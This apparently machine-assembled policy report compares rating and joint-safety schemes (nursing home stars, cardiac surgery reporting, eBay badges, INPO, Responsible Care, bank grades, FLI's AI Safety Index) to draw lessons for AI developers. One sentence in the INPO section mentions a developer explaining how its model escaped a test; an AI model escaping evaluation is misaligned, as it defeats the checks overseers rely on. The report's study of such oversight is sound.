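Health systems were more likely to choose highly rated nursing homes for their preferred networks. Huckfeldt, Weissblum and colleagues (2018), in *Do Skilled Nursing Facilities Selected to Participate in Preferred Provider Networks Have Higher Quality...*, compared 162 homes that six health systems selected with 1,092 others in the same areas. Before the networks began, 69% of the preferred homes had four or five stars, against 45% of the rest. But stars were clearly not the only factor, since those percentages imply that the systems passed over roughly 490 highly rated homes and chose about 50 with three stars or fewer.

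The six systems seem to have relied heavily on familiarity when choosing nursing homes. They were already sending 46% of their nursing home patients to the homes they later preferred. In a study by McHugh and colleagues (2017), researchers who visited hospitals also found that the hospitals built their networks from homes they had long used, according to *Readmission Rates Decline When Hospitals Develop Skilled Nursing Facility Networks*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health. This fits the laboratory finding that reputations matter more for choosing new partners than for judging existing ones. AI developers that already exchange warnings might likewise pay little attention to each other's grades.

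The most selective network included 3% of the homes in its area, and the least selective included 37%. Cooperation within a network could be close. One hospital in McHugh's study had a nurse practitioner visit patients in its partner homes every day, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Preferred skilled nursing facility networks can lead to greater readmission rate reductions*. A hospital could hardly do that for dozens of homes, so having fewer partners may have let it do more with each.

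Patients may have benefited. At the four hospitals with formal networks, the share of patients who had to return to hospital from a nursing home fell from 24% in 2009 to 18% in 2013. At 12 hospitals without networks, it fell from 21.5% to 20%. But the hospitals with networks started with a higher rate, so they had more room to improve. Across all patients, not just those in nursing homes, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

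Less is known about the homes that the hospitals did not choose. McKnight's Long-Term Care News (2017) reported that hospitals in McHugh's study said their networks spurred other homes to compete and improve. That would support the widening prediction, but it is the hospitals' own impression. Huckfeldt and colleagues had no data on how the chosen homes or the others fared after the networks began.

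### A three-star admission bar

In one case, the government has made a minimum star rating a condition of partnership. Medicare normally pays for recovery in a nursing home only after a hospital stay of at least three days. It waives this rule for accountable care organisations that share in losses, if the patient goes to a partner home. The regulation, in eCFR's *Waivers of payment rules or other Medicare requirements*, requires a partner to "have and maintain an overall rating of 3 or higher".

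Under CMS's *Skilled Nursing Facility 3-Day Rule Waiver Guidance* (2026), a new home with no stars yet cannot become a partner, however good it is. When a partner drops to two stars, CMS suggests that the organisation warn it about the consequences and remove it from the list if it can't recover. Organisations can remove a partner at any time but can generally add one only for the following year. A home that loses its place in March and regains its third star in May may therefore have to wait until January to return.

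The exclusion is limited. A two-star home can still take patients who have spent three days in hospital, and the waiver rule doesn't stop hospitals from working with the home in other ways. A joint AI safety body could likewise require a certain grade only for its most sensitive work.

The bar also gives some homes a reason to underreport injuries. As the second row of the table above shows, a home with two stars for inspections can reach three overall by getting five for its quality measures. It might get those five stars by taking better care of its residents or by reporting fewer of their injuries. A study of homes close to the bar could show which happens more often, and whether homes far below it stop trying to reach it.

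### Homes at the bottom

Star ratings gave the worst nursing homes a reason to improve, because those homes were losing patients. But a small improvement brought little financial reward. In *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) calculated average profits at 1,219 Californian homes between 2009 and 2013.

| Overall stars | Profit per patient per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | $8.52 |
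| 2 | $9.23 |
| 3 | $10.44 |
| 4 | $13.25 |
| 5 | $16.88 |

For a home with 87 residents, about the average in California, going from one star to two would be worth roughly $23,000 a year on these figures, and going from four to five about $115,000. The real rewards could be larger or smaller, since homes with more stars may also have richer patients or better managers. Still, if AI customers mainly want the safest supplier, a developer that raises its grade from F to D may gain almost nothing.

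Financial incentives alone do not seem to bring poor performers up to standard either. Medicare has a separate programme that pays nursing homes less if too many of their patients return to hospital. Burke, Xu and Rose (2022), in *Skilled Nursing Facility Performance and Readmission Rates Under Value-Based Purchasing*, studied 14,959 homes in the programme and found that only 0.7% of those that initially performed poorly improved enough to avoid a penalty. They suggest that the incentives may be too weak, particularly for homes in underserved areas. In the evidence that Dranove and Jin reviewed, however, low-quality homes improved relative to better ones after public ratings began. Both findings can hold, since a home can improve and still fall short of the threshold for avoiding a penalty.

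The homes that Huckfeldt's six systems passed over also had a larger share of residents on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes (62%, compared with 47% in the preferred homes). Some of the excluded homes may have lacked money more than goodwill, and losing hospital patients would not help them hire nurses.

### Inflated scores

Nursing homes' scores on the measures they reported themselves rose quickly. In Han's data, the share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40% in 2009 to about 60% in 2013. Inspection stars hardly moved, but the contrast proves little because CMS fixes the share of homes at each inspection level. Inspection stars would have stayed flat even if every home had improved.

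Han and colleagues have better evidence that nursing homes inflate their self-reported scores. A home's inspection stars were only weakly correlated with its self-reported stars in the same year, at about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Patients' complaints tracked the inspections more closely than the overall rating. Homes that stood to earn more from extra stars were also more likely to gain them through self-reporting. These patterns don't prove that any particular home lied, because inspections and quality measures cover different things. They estimated that about 6% of the homes they considered suspect were likely to have inflated their scores.

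Later evidence is more direct. The inspector general of the US health department found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that injured residents badly enough to put them in hospital (HHS OIG, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025). The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that investigators checked, so the best scores on this measure may have gone to the homes that concealed the most.

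A fall resembles an AI safety incident because the organisation responsible often knows about it first and looks worse if it reports it. The inspector general could find the unreported falls because hospitals had records of the injured residents they treated, but many AI incidents leave no record outside the company. A rater that lowered a developer's grade for each reported incident could expect at least as much concealment, and rivals would lose the warnings that those reports would have given them.

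CMS has tried several remedies. It replaced homes' own staffing figures with payroll data and gives one star for staffing to a home that submits none, treating silence sceptically in line with Grossman's theory. It also audits homes that may have wrongly recorded residents as having schizophrenia, because the ratings do not count antipsychotic use against a home when the resident has that diagnosis. A home that fails the audit has its quality rating cut to one star for six months, but CMS may be more lenient if the home admits the errors before the audit starts. A safety rater could offer developers the same incentive to admit errors, but it would need an auditor's access to make the threat of an audit credible.

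### Two ways to improve heart surgery

Nursing homes got public ratings and closer partnerships at about the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The comparison is clearer in heart surgery, because New York published its hospitals' results while hospitals in northern New England shared theirs privately.

At the end of 1990, New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. It adjusted the rates for how ill each hospital's patients were. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) found that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, a drop of 41%. The unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The adjusted rate fell more because hospitals recorded their patients as increasingly ill. Patients may have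 been sicker, but hospitals also had a new reason to record every ailment.

In Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont, all 23 heart surgeons joined a programme that compared their results confidentially. They also trained in quality improvement and visited each other's hospitals to see how other teams worked. In *A Regional Intervention to Improve the Hospital Mortality Associated With Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, O'Connor and colleagues (1996) counted 74 fewer deaths after these steps than expected from earlier results, a reduction of 24%.

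*Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali et al., 1997) found that deaths after bypass surgery fell by a similar proportion over a similar period in Massachusetts, which had neither programme. Surgeons everywhere were getting better at the operation, so neither programme can have caused all of its own decline. The declines therefore don't establish that publicity worked better than cooperation, or that both worked.

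New York's results look better against the whole country than against Massachusetts alone. Among older patients on Medicare, Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. The public reports may explain some of that difference. But the figures for New York and northern New England cover different years and use different adjustments, so they cannot show which approach saved more lives.

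Hospitals in the New England programme shared evidence of their own failures and let outsiders watch them work, without a public rating. These practices are close to incident reporting and joint evaluation among AI developers. But the hospitals were spread across three largely rural states and probably competed for few of the same patients. AI developers sell to the same customers, so they might be less frank.

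### Avoiding the sickest patients

A surgeon can lower their published death rate by operating better or by declining patients who are likely to die. New York adjusted its published rates for how ill patients were, in order to remove the incentive to decline them, but a surgeon may notice risks that the formula leaves out.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for such selection in New York and Pennsylvania, which also published results. They followed all older heart attack patients, not only those who had bypass surgery, so that they could tell better surgery from easier cases, and compared the trends with those in other states. After the reports appeared, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, outcomes for sicker patients worsened, and the cost of care rose. The reports also seem to have improved the matching of patients to hospitals,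 with more of the severe cases going to teaching hospitals, but the researchers concluded that the overall effect was harmful, at least in the short run.

Peterson and colleagues found more reassuring evidence about access. After publication began, the share of older New Yorkers who left the state for a bypass fell slightly, and heart attack patients in New York became more likely to have the operation. These are averages, so the sickest patients could still have been treated worse, and Dranove and colleagues looked for that effect.

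If outsiders judge a joint safety body by counting its members' incidents, the body can improve its record by refusing the least safe developer, just as a surgeon can by refusing the sickest patients. Judging it by how much each developer improved after joining would be fairer, and would give it some reason to admit less safe developers.

### When eBay raised its bar

Online marketplaces have thousands of sellers, so researchers can observe what happens when a certifier becomes stricter. In 2009 eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that was harder to earn. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar*, compared product categories where the share of sellers with a badge fell sharply and categories where it fell less.

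Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers know only whether a seller has a badge. If the badge requires a quality of at least 50, buyers value badged sellers at 75 and the rest at 25. If the requirement rises to 70, those values rise to 85 and 35.

| Seller's quality | Buyers' estimate, bar of 50 | Buyers' estimate, bar of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 85 |
| 60 | 75 | 35 |
| 20 | 25 | 35 |

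The best seller gains because its badge is more exclusive. The worst also gains, because some fairly good sellers now have no badge either. The seller at 60 loses heavily and has the most reason to leave.

Consistent with this pattern, more new sellers entered the categories where the badge had become scarcer, and they came disproportionately from the top and bottom of the quality range. Their average quality rose. A stricter badge can therefore improve a market on average and still attract more bad sellers, which is a poor result wherever overall safety depends on the least safe participant.

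A joint safety body that raised its admission standard could similarly do the most harm to developers in the middle, which are often the most able to improve. Public grades would reduce this harm, because outsiders could tell a developer that narrowly missed the standard from one that fell far short. The eBay result about new sellers is less likely to apply to AI, because a seller can join eBay in an afternoon, while a new frontier developer needs billions of dollars.

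### Customers, partners and rivals

Most of these studies measure what customers do, because admissions, prices and sales leave records. In the hospital networks, organisations also used ratings to choose partners. But hospitals and nursing homes do not compete. Hospitals send patients to nursing homes, so each gains when the other does well, whereas an AI developer that helps another may strengthen a competitor.

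A closer test would measure whether nursing homes in the same town shared training or infection warnings less often after one of them received a one-star rating. Medicare's records do not cover such sharing. In the heart surgery studies, the hospitals that cooperated most closely had no published grades, and New York's researchers measured deaths but not whether surgeons still advised competing hospitals. Industries whose competitors share safety information through formal bodies offer more evidence on this question. One example is nuclear power, which keeps its plant ratings confidential.

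## Histories of joint safety bodies in nuclear power, chemicals and banking

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that sets standards for its members and inspects and grades their plants. The public never sees the grades, but the chief executives know each other's and still share safety information.

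### How INPO grades nuclear plants

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's inspections because it was considering whether oil companies needed a similar body. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team analysed the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and took another week or two to review its findings. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5.

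Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives, who had the power to act on the grades, and told them how every site had scored. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites got a 1, the top grade, and only 10% to 15%, or seven to ten sites, got a 3 or 4. At a larger dinner, the president named only the plants with a 1, so most of the industry did not learn the other plants' grades.

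A low grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) brought a plant more contact with its peers. Executives at other companies sometimes offered to lend staff to a struggling company, and INPO checked more often whether that company's repairs were on schedule. According to INPO's chapter in the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), weaker plants still get priority for help, and INPO expected its members to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

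Members must also report events at their plants to a shared database, the most urgent within six working days. If INPO decides that all members can learn from an event, it can issue recommendations that they must act on. AI developers find this kind of incident reporting the hardest, and INPO thinks it depends on confidentiality. Members promise not to share its reports with outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and to avoid bringing them into lawsuits. The heart surgeons in northern New England also compared their failures in private, but INPO adds grades and a way to enforce its standards.

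### Why operators with low grades stayed

Since INPO began, every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously. That seems to contradict the prediction that low-rated firms will opt out, but nuclear operators had unusually strong reasons to stay.

American nuclear operators all stood to lose from one company's accident. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, takes its title from this situation. According to the National Commission, the public reaction to the accident kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, although only one company had run the plant. Good operators therefore had a reason to help bad ones, who could expect help as well as criticism.

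The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could also close a plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) normally tells a company about any breach of federal rules so that the company can report it. If the company doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. Rees later called the NRC a "gorilla in the closet". A company that left INPO would still have faced the NRC, but without its peers' help.

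Insurance made it even harder to leave INPO, which no operator has tried to do. Nuclear operators jointly own the company that insures their plants against damage, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer receives INPO's assessments and charges the best plants less. An operator that left INPO would have to show that it had arranged equally good oversight, and even then the National Commission expected the insurer's board to consider cancelling the operator's cover.

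AI developers can suffer from each other's accidents too, but they do not need to belong to a joint safety body to get insurance or stay in business. They also compete with each other, whereas many utilities were local monopolies when they founded INPO and lost no customers by warning each other. INPO says members have kept sharing since some began to compete, which is more encouraging. But power companies all sell the same electricity, and advice about a faulty valve does little to help a rival win customers. An AI developer that explains how its model escaped a test might reveal how the model works.

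### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's power was at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The following year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters, but was not satisfied with the company's response.

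The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The National Commission says that the rest of the industry concluded INPO had "a great deal of clout".

Still, more than two years passed between INPO's warning and the shutdown. During that time, people living near Peach Bottom could not see its grade. Private pressure from other companies was not enough, and the regulator had to close the plant. A public grade might have forced the company to act sooner, but it might also have made the company less open with inspectors. One case is not enough to tell which effect would have been larger.

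### Public assessments of the same plants

INPO has never been the only body grading nuclear plants. The NRC publishes its own assessments, and in the 1990s it scored plants under an earlier scheme. NRC (1997) averaged those scores by owner to see whether some companies' plants did consistently worse. The current scheme has five categories. For 2025, the NRC put five of the country's 95 reactors in the second-best category and named them. Those reactors received extra inspections (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

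NRC inspectors grade a plant on whether it complies with federal rules in specific areas, while INPO grades it against the best practice in the industry. A plant can therefore comply with every rule and still get a 3 from INPO. Peers need INPO's finer grade to decide which plants need help, whereas the public mainly wants to know whether a plant is safe enough to run.

Safety assessments in nuclear power were only partly secret, because the regulator publicly identified weaker plants. Operators kept cooperating anyway. This counts only a little against the prediction that public ratings would narrow cooperation, since operators could hardly leave INPO.

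It is also hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants. The National Commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns fell significantly over 30 years, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

### Responsible Care without inspectors

Many chemical firms stayed out of their industry's safety programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started the programme, Responsible Care, the next year, and American companies adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry as a whole fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

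Firms could have left the work to others, since a better reputation for the industry also benefits companies outside the trade association. Jennifer Nash, who compared such programmes, found that associations imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the early American programme, in which every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to work continually on reducing waste, for example, but the codes set no targets for the reduction. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association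 could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 and giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. For each type of plant in each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of workers would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than that. They then combined each company's plants into a single score.

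Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, membership protected firms from pressure that might have made them cleaner.

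### Who joined, and why

Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care than comparable cleaner ones. This fits club theory, which predicts adverse selection when entry rules are weak. Large companies and those with well-known brands were also more likely to belong, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

In 2003, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the programmes of four trade associations and argued that a credible threat of expulsion helps to prevent adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to let others do the work.

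But adverse selection does not fully explain the membership. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left to protect their reputations. The original members already belonged to the trade association when it made Responsible Care compulsory, so many had never chosen the programme. Dirtier firms may also have joined because they had more to learn. In a weakest-link problem, attracting the worst performers would be a success if they then improved, but the emissions data show little sign of improvement.

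Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, took a different approach to the problem that firms choose whether to join. A company joins with all its plants at once, so political pressure on its plant in New Jersey may bring its plant in Louisiana into the programme without directly affecting pollution there. They used such outside influences on membership to separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They also found no reduction in pollution on average, and some of their estimates suggested an increase.

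The results for accidents were much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a figure of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

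One plausible reason a programme without inspectors would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion is obvious and expensive for the company that suffers it, so advice on preventing one is worth taking even if nobody checks. Reducing routine emissions, however, may cost a company more than it saves. By analogy, AI developers might readily use each other's warnings about attacks on their own systems but neglect dangers that mostly threaten other people.

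The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. This benefits members, but it may also give them less reason to police one another. Nuclear operators put pressure on the weakest operator partly because they expected to suffer for its mistakes.

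### What outside certification added

Andrew King's research with Lenox, which criticised Responsible Care, had a direct role in the programme's reform, according to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. In 2002 the trade association responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor.

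Certification had no clear effect on pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification was introduced. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible difference in emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results do not rule out an effect, especially on accidents, which are rare.

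The auditors mainly checked whether a company had the required management system, and a company can have one and still pollute. They also gave no grades that would have let members compare companies. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, watch operators deal with simulated emergencies. This suggests that an outside audit of an AI developer will add little if it only confirms that the developer has a safety policy and follows its own procedures.

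Responsible Care also had a conflict of interest, because the association that ran it lobbied for the industry. The National Commission found the same conflict in the oil industry, where the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards and also fought regulation. One industry representative said that the institute's proposed standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". INPO largely avoids this conflict by not lobbying for nuclear power, since lobbying could make its judgements look less objective.

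### Why bank grades are secret

Banking offers better evidence about firms that avoid help because accepting it would make them look weak, though it has no close equivalent of INPO. American supervisors grade every bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The grades are called CAMELS, after the initials. A bank learns its grade but may not reveal it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, publishes only the number of banks with a 4 or 5 and their total assets.

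Supervisors keep the grades secret mainly because depositors and lenders can withdraw their money very quickly. A bank with a 4 might recover in a year if it could deal with its bad loans quietly, but fail in a week if its grade became public. Secrecy also makes bankers more willing to be frank with examiners. A bank with a poor grade still pays more for deposit insurance and may have trouble getting permission to expand.

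The danger of a bank run is a weak argument for keeping AI safety grades secret. Customers might leave a developer that gets an F, but they have no deposits to withdraw, so they cannot bankrupt it in a week as a bank's customers can. The argument that firms are franker when grades are secret applies to both banking and AI.

### Paying more to avoid being seen

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lends to banks through its discount window. Any sound bank with suitable collateral can borrow there, so the window should work as a shared safety net. But from 2003 the Federal Reserve charged more than banks normally paid each other, so a bank that borrowed there might look as if nobody else would lend to it. The Federal Reserve did not name borrowers, but it published weekly totals for each regional district, which traders could use to try to guess who had borrowed.

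When credit became scarce in August 2007, the Federal Reserve cut the extra charge on discount window loans and offered them for up to 30 days. Four of the largest American banks each borrowed $500 million, partly to show that using the window was respectable. Most banks still stayed away. That September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and British depositors queued to withdraw their savings from the bank, which gave American banks a clear reason for caution.

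In December 2007 the Federal Reserve introduced the Term Auction Facility, which lent to the same banks against the same collateral but was designed to avoid stigma:

- Banks bid for a fixed amount of money on a set day, so taking part did not suggest a sudden emergency.
- No bank could take more than a tenth of the money, so a fully used auction always had at least ten borrowers.
- The winners all paid the same rate, which the bids determined, so the loan did not carry a penalty.
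- The money arrived about three days later, so a bank in desperate need that day would have had to go elsewhere.

At the first auction, 93 bidders asked for about $62 billion when $20 billion was available. The winners paid 4.65% interest, slightly less than the discount window's 4.75%. By early 2009, banks owed almost $500 billion through the facility.

In later auctions, banks often bid more than the discount window charged. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015) used these bids in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* to estimate the cost of stigma. A bank that bids 5% at the auction when the window charges 4.75% is apparently willing to pay at least 0.25 percentage points more to avoid the window. On average, banks were willing to pay about 0.44 points more, and 1.26 points more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. On a 28-day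 loan of $1 billion, those premiums come to about $340,000 and $980,000.

Banks were willing to pay this premium even though the discount window was more convenient, since it supplied money the same day and allowed early repayment. The bids do not show whether the weakest banks felt the stigma most, because healthy banks also had reputations to protect. But they are the clearest evidence in these histories that firms will pay to avoid a source of help when using it makes them look weak.

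The secrecy of CAMELS grades may even have contributed to the stigma of borrowing at the window. A bank normally needed a reasonable grade to borrow at the standard rate, so its borrowing was partly a sign that supervisors considered it sound. But lenders could not see the grade and suspected that the bank was in trouble. A public safety grade might similarly make it easier for a well-rated AI developer to ask its rivals for advice, because they would be less likely to take the request as an admission of a safety problem, but it would not protect a developer with an F in this way.

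The auction's design is easier to transfer. A developer that contacts its rivals only after something has gone wrong reveals a problem each time it does so. Sending a report reveals much less if all members report on the same day each month. INPO's members already send in operating data every month, whether or not anything has happened.

### When publication restored confidence

Secrecy became harder to defend in early 2009, when investors distrusted nearly every large American bank. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors estimated how much each of the 19 largest would lose in a deep recession and published the results that May. Ten needed to raise a total of about $75 billion. By November, nine had raised enough, while the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, needed more money from the government.

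Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve at the time, later called the exercise one of the critical turning points of the crisis. He was judging his own policy, but market data offer some support. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, but not how large the gaps were. The results therefore gave them new information, and shares in banks with larger gaps did worse.

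This fits Goldstein and Leitner's case for disclosure in bad times. In calmer times, the Hirshleifer effect would be the greater worry.

Besides publishing the results, the government had promised to supply capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately, so a bank with a bad result had a way to recover. European supervisors had less success in July 2010. They tested 91 banks and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but the country needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks. A lenient public test can therefore damage trust in the tester without revealing which firms are weak.

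A similar promise for AI developers might be to offer engineers and security advice to any company that received a low safety grade. INPO already works this way. The offer would depend on existing members' willingness to help a competitor, which is much less certain than a government's willingness to save its banks.

### Who sees the grade, and who can leave

| Arrangement | Who learns of a firm's weakness | What follows | Can the firm avoid it? |
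|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Other chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator | Help, peer pressure and dearer insurance | In theory, but none has left |
| Responsible Care before certification | The trade association, from the firm's own assessment | Offers of help | Yes, by leaving the association |
| CAMELS grades | The bank and its supervisors | Dearer deposit insurance and limits on expansion | No |
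| Discount window | The central bank, and anyone who guesses correctly | Suspicion from lenders | Yes, by borrowing elsewhere |
| 2009 stress test | Everyone | An order to raise capital, with government money in reserve | No |

Firms with bad results improved, or at least kept taking part, where they could not easily leave and had help to recover. This happened with private grades at INPO and with public results in the 2009 bank stress test, so secrecy may matter less than it appears. Banks were most likely to avoid the discount window, where borrowing was voluntary and could itself reveal weakness. A joint AI safety body is currently more like the discount window, because a developer can decline to join and keep building models.

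These histories cannot show which feature of a joint safety body leads its members to cooperate. INPO has confidential grades, expert inspectors, a powerful regulator and an insurer that discourages members from leaving, and Responsible Care began with none of these. If INPO had published its grades and kept everything else, its members might have cooperated just as well or become much more guarded. Researchers also tend to write about successes and disasters, so joint safety bodies that quietly achieved nothing are probably missing from the record.

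None of these studies measured whether a firm shared more or less with its competitors after receiving a bad grade. INPO could probably find out, because it holds both the plants' grades and their event reports. It could check whether a plant whose grade worsens from 2 to 3 reports fewer minor problems the following year. However, this would only show the effect of grades that the public cannot see.

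## How AI developers have responded to published scorecards

AI developers can choose whether to help the organisations that grade them. The Future of Life Institute sends a questionnaire to every company in its AI Safety Index and publishes a list of those that reply. Replying to a critic is different from warning a rival, but both are voluntary and can expose a company's weaknesses. If a company stopped replying after a bad grade, that would broadly fit the prediction that ratings narrow cooperation.

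### How the institute grades a company

For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, benchmark results and news reports. On 20 April, it also sent the companies 35 questions about matters they rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers and how they use new models internally.

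Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains closest to their own field.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of what the experts consider | Best grade, July 2026 | Worst grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities | C+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether danger thresholds are measurable | B- | F |
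| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | Reporting of serious incidents | B+ | D- |

The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one expert can give the most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, with an A+ worth 4.3 points and an F worth 0, and then averages the six domains. Because the domains count equally, a single governance indicator tends to matter more than a single information-sharing one.

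Anthropic came first in July 2026 with a C+ and a score of 2.66. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) failed. The experts grade against an absolute standard, so every company could have passed.

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary. The editions are also not strictly comparable, because between December 2025 and July 2026 two experts left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use.

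The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The record of which companies answer its questions should show, at least roughly, whether they respond to that pressure by opening up or by withdrawing.

### Who answered

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, reports that only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) engaged with its questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu answered the next questionnaire, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), but the other four companies in that edition did not. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined in for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

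The table shows each company's grade and score, and whether it answered the questionnaire for that edition. Companies that only pointed to public material count as not answering.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13), no | C+ (2.64), no | C+ (2.67), yes | C+ (2.66), yes |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32), no | C (2.10), yes | C+ (2.31), yes | C (2.28), yes |
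| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55), no | C- (1.76), no | C (2.08), yes | C (2.01), yes |
| Meta | F (0.65), no | D (1.06), no | D (1.10), no | D+ (1.32), yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.11), yes | F (0.62), yes | D (1.12), yes | D- (0.88), yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98), no | D- (0.87), no |
| xAI | D- (0.75), yes | D (1.23), yes | D (1.17), yes | F (0.65), no |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37), no | D (1.02), no | F (0.47), no |
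| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33), no |
| Companies that answered | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

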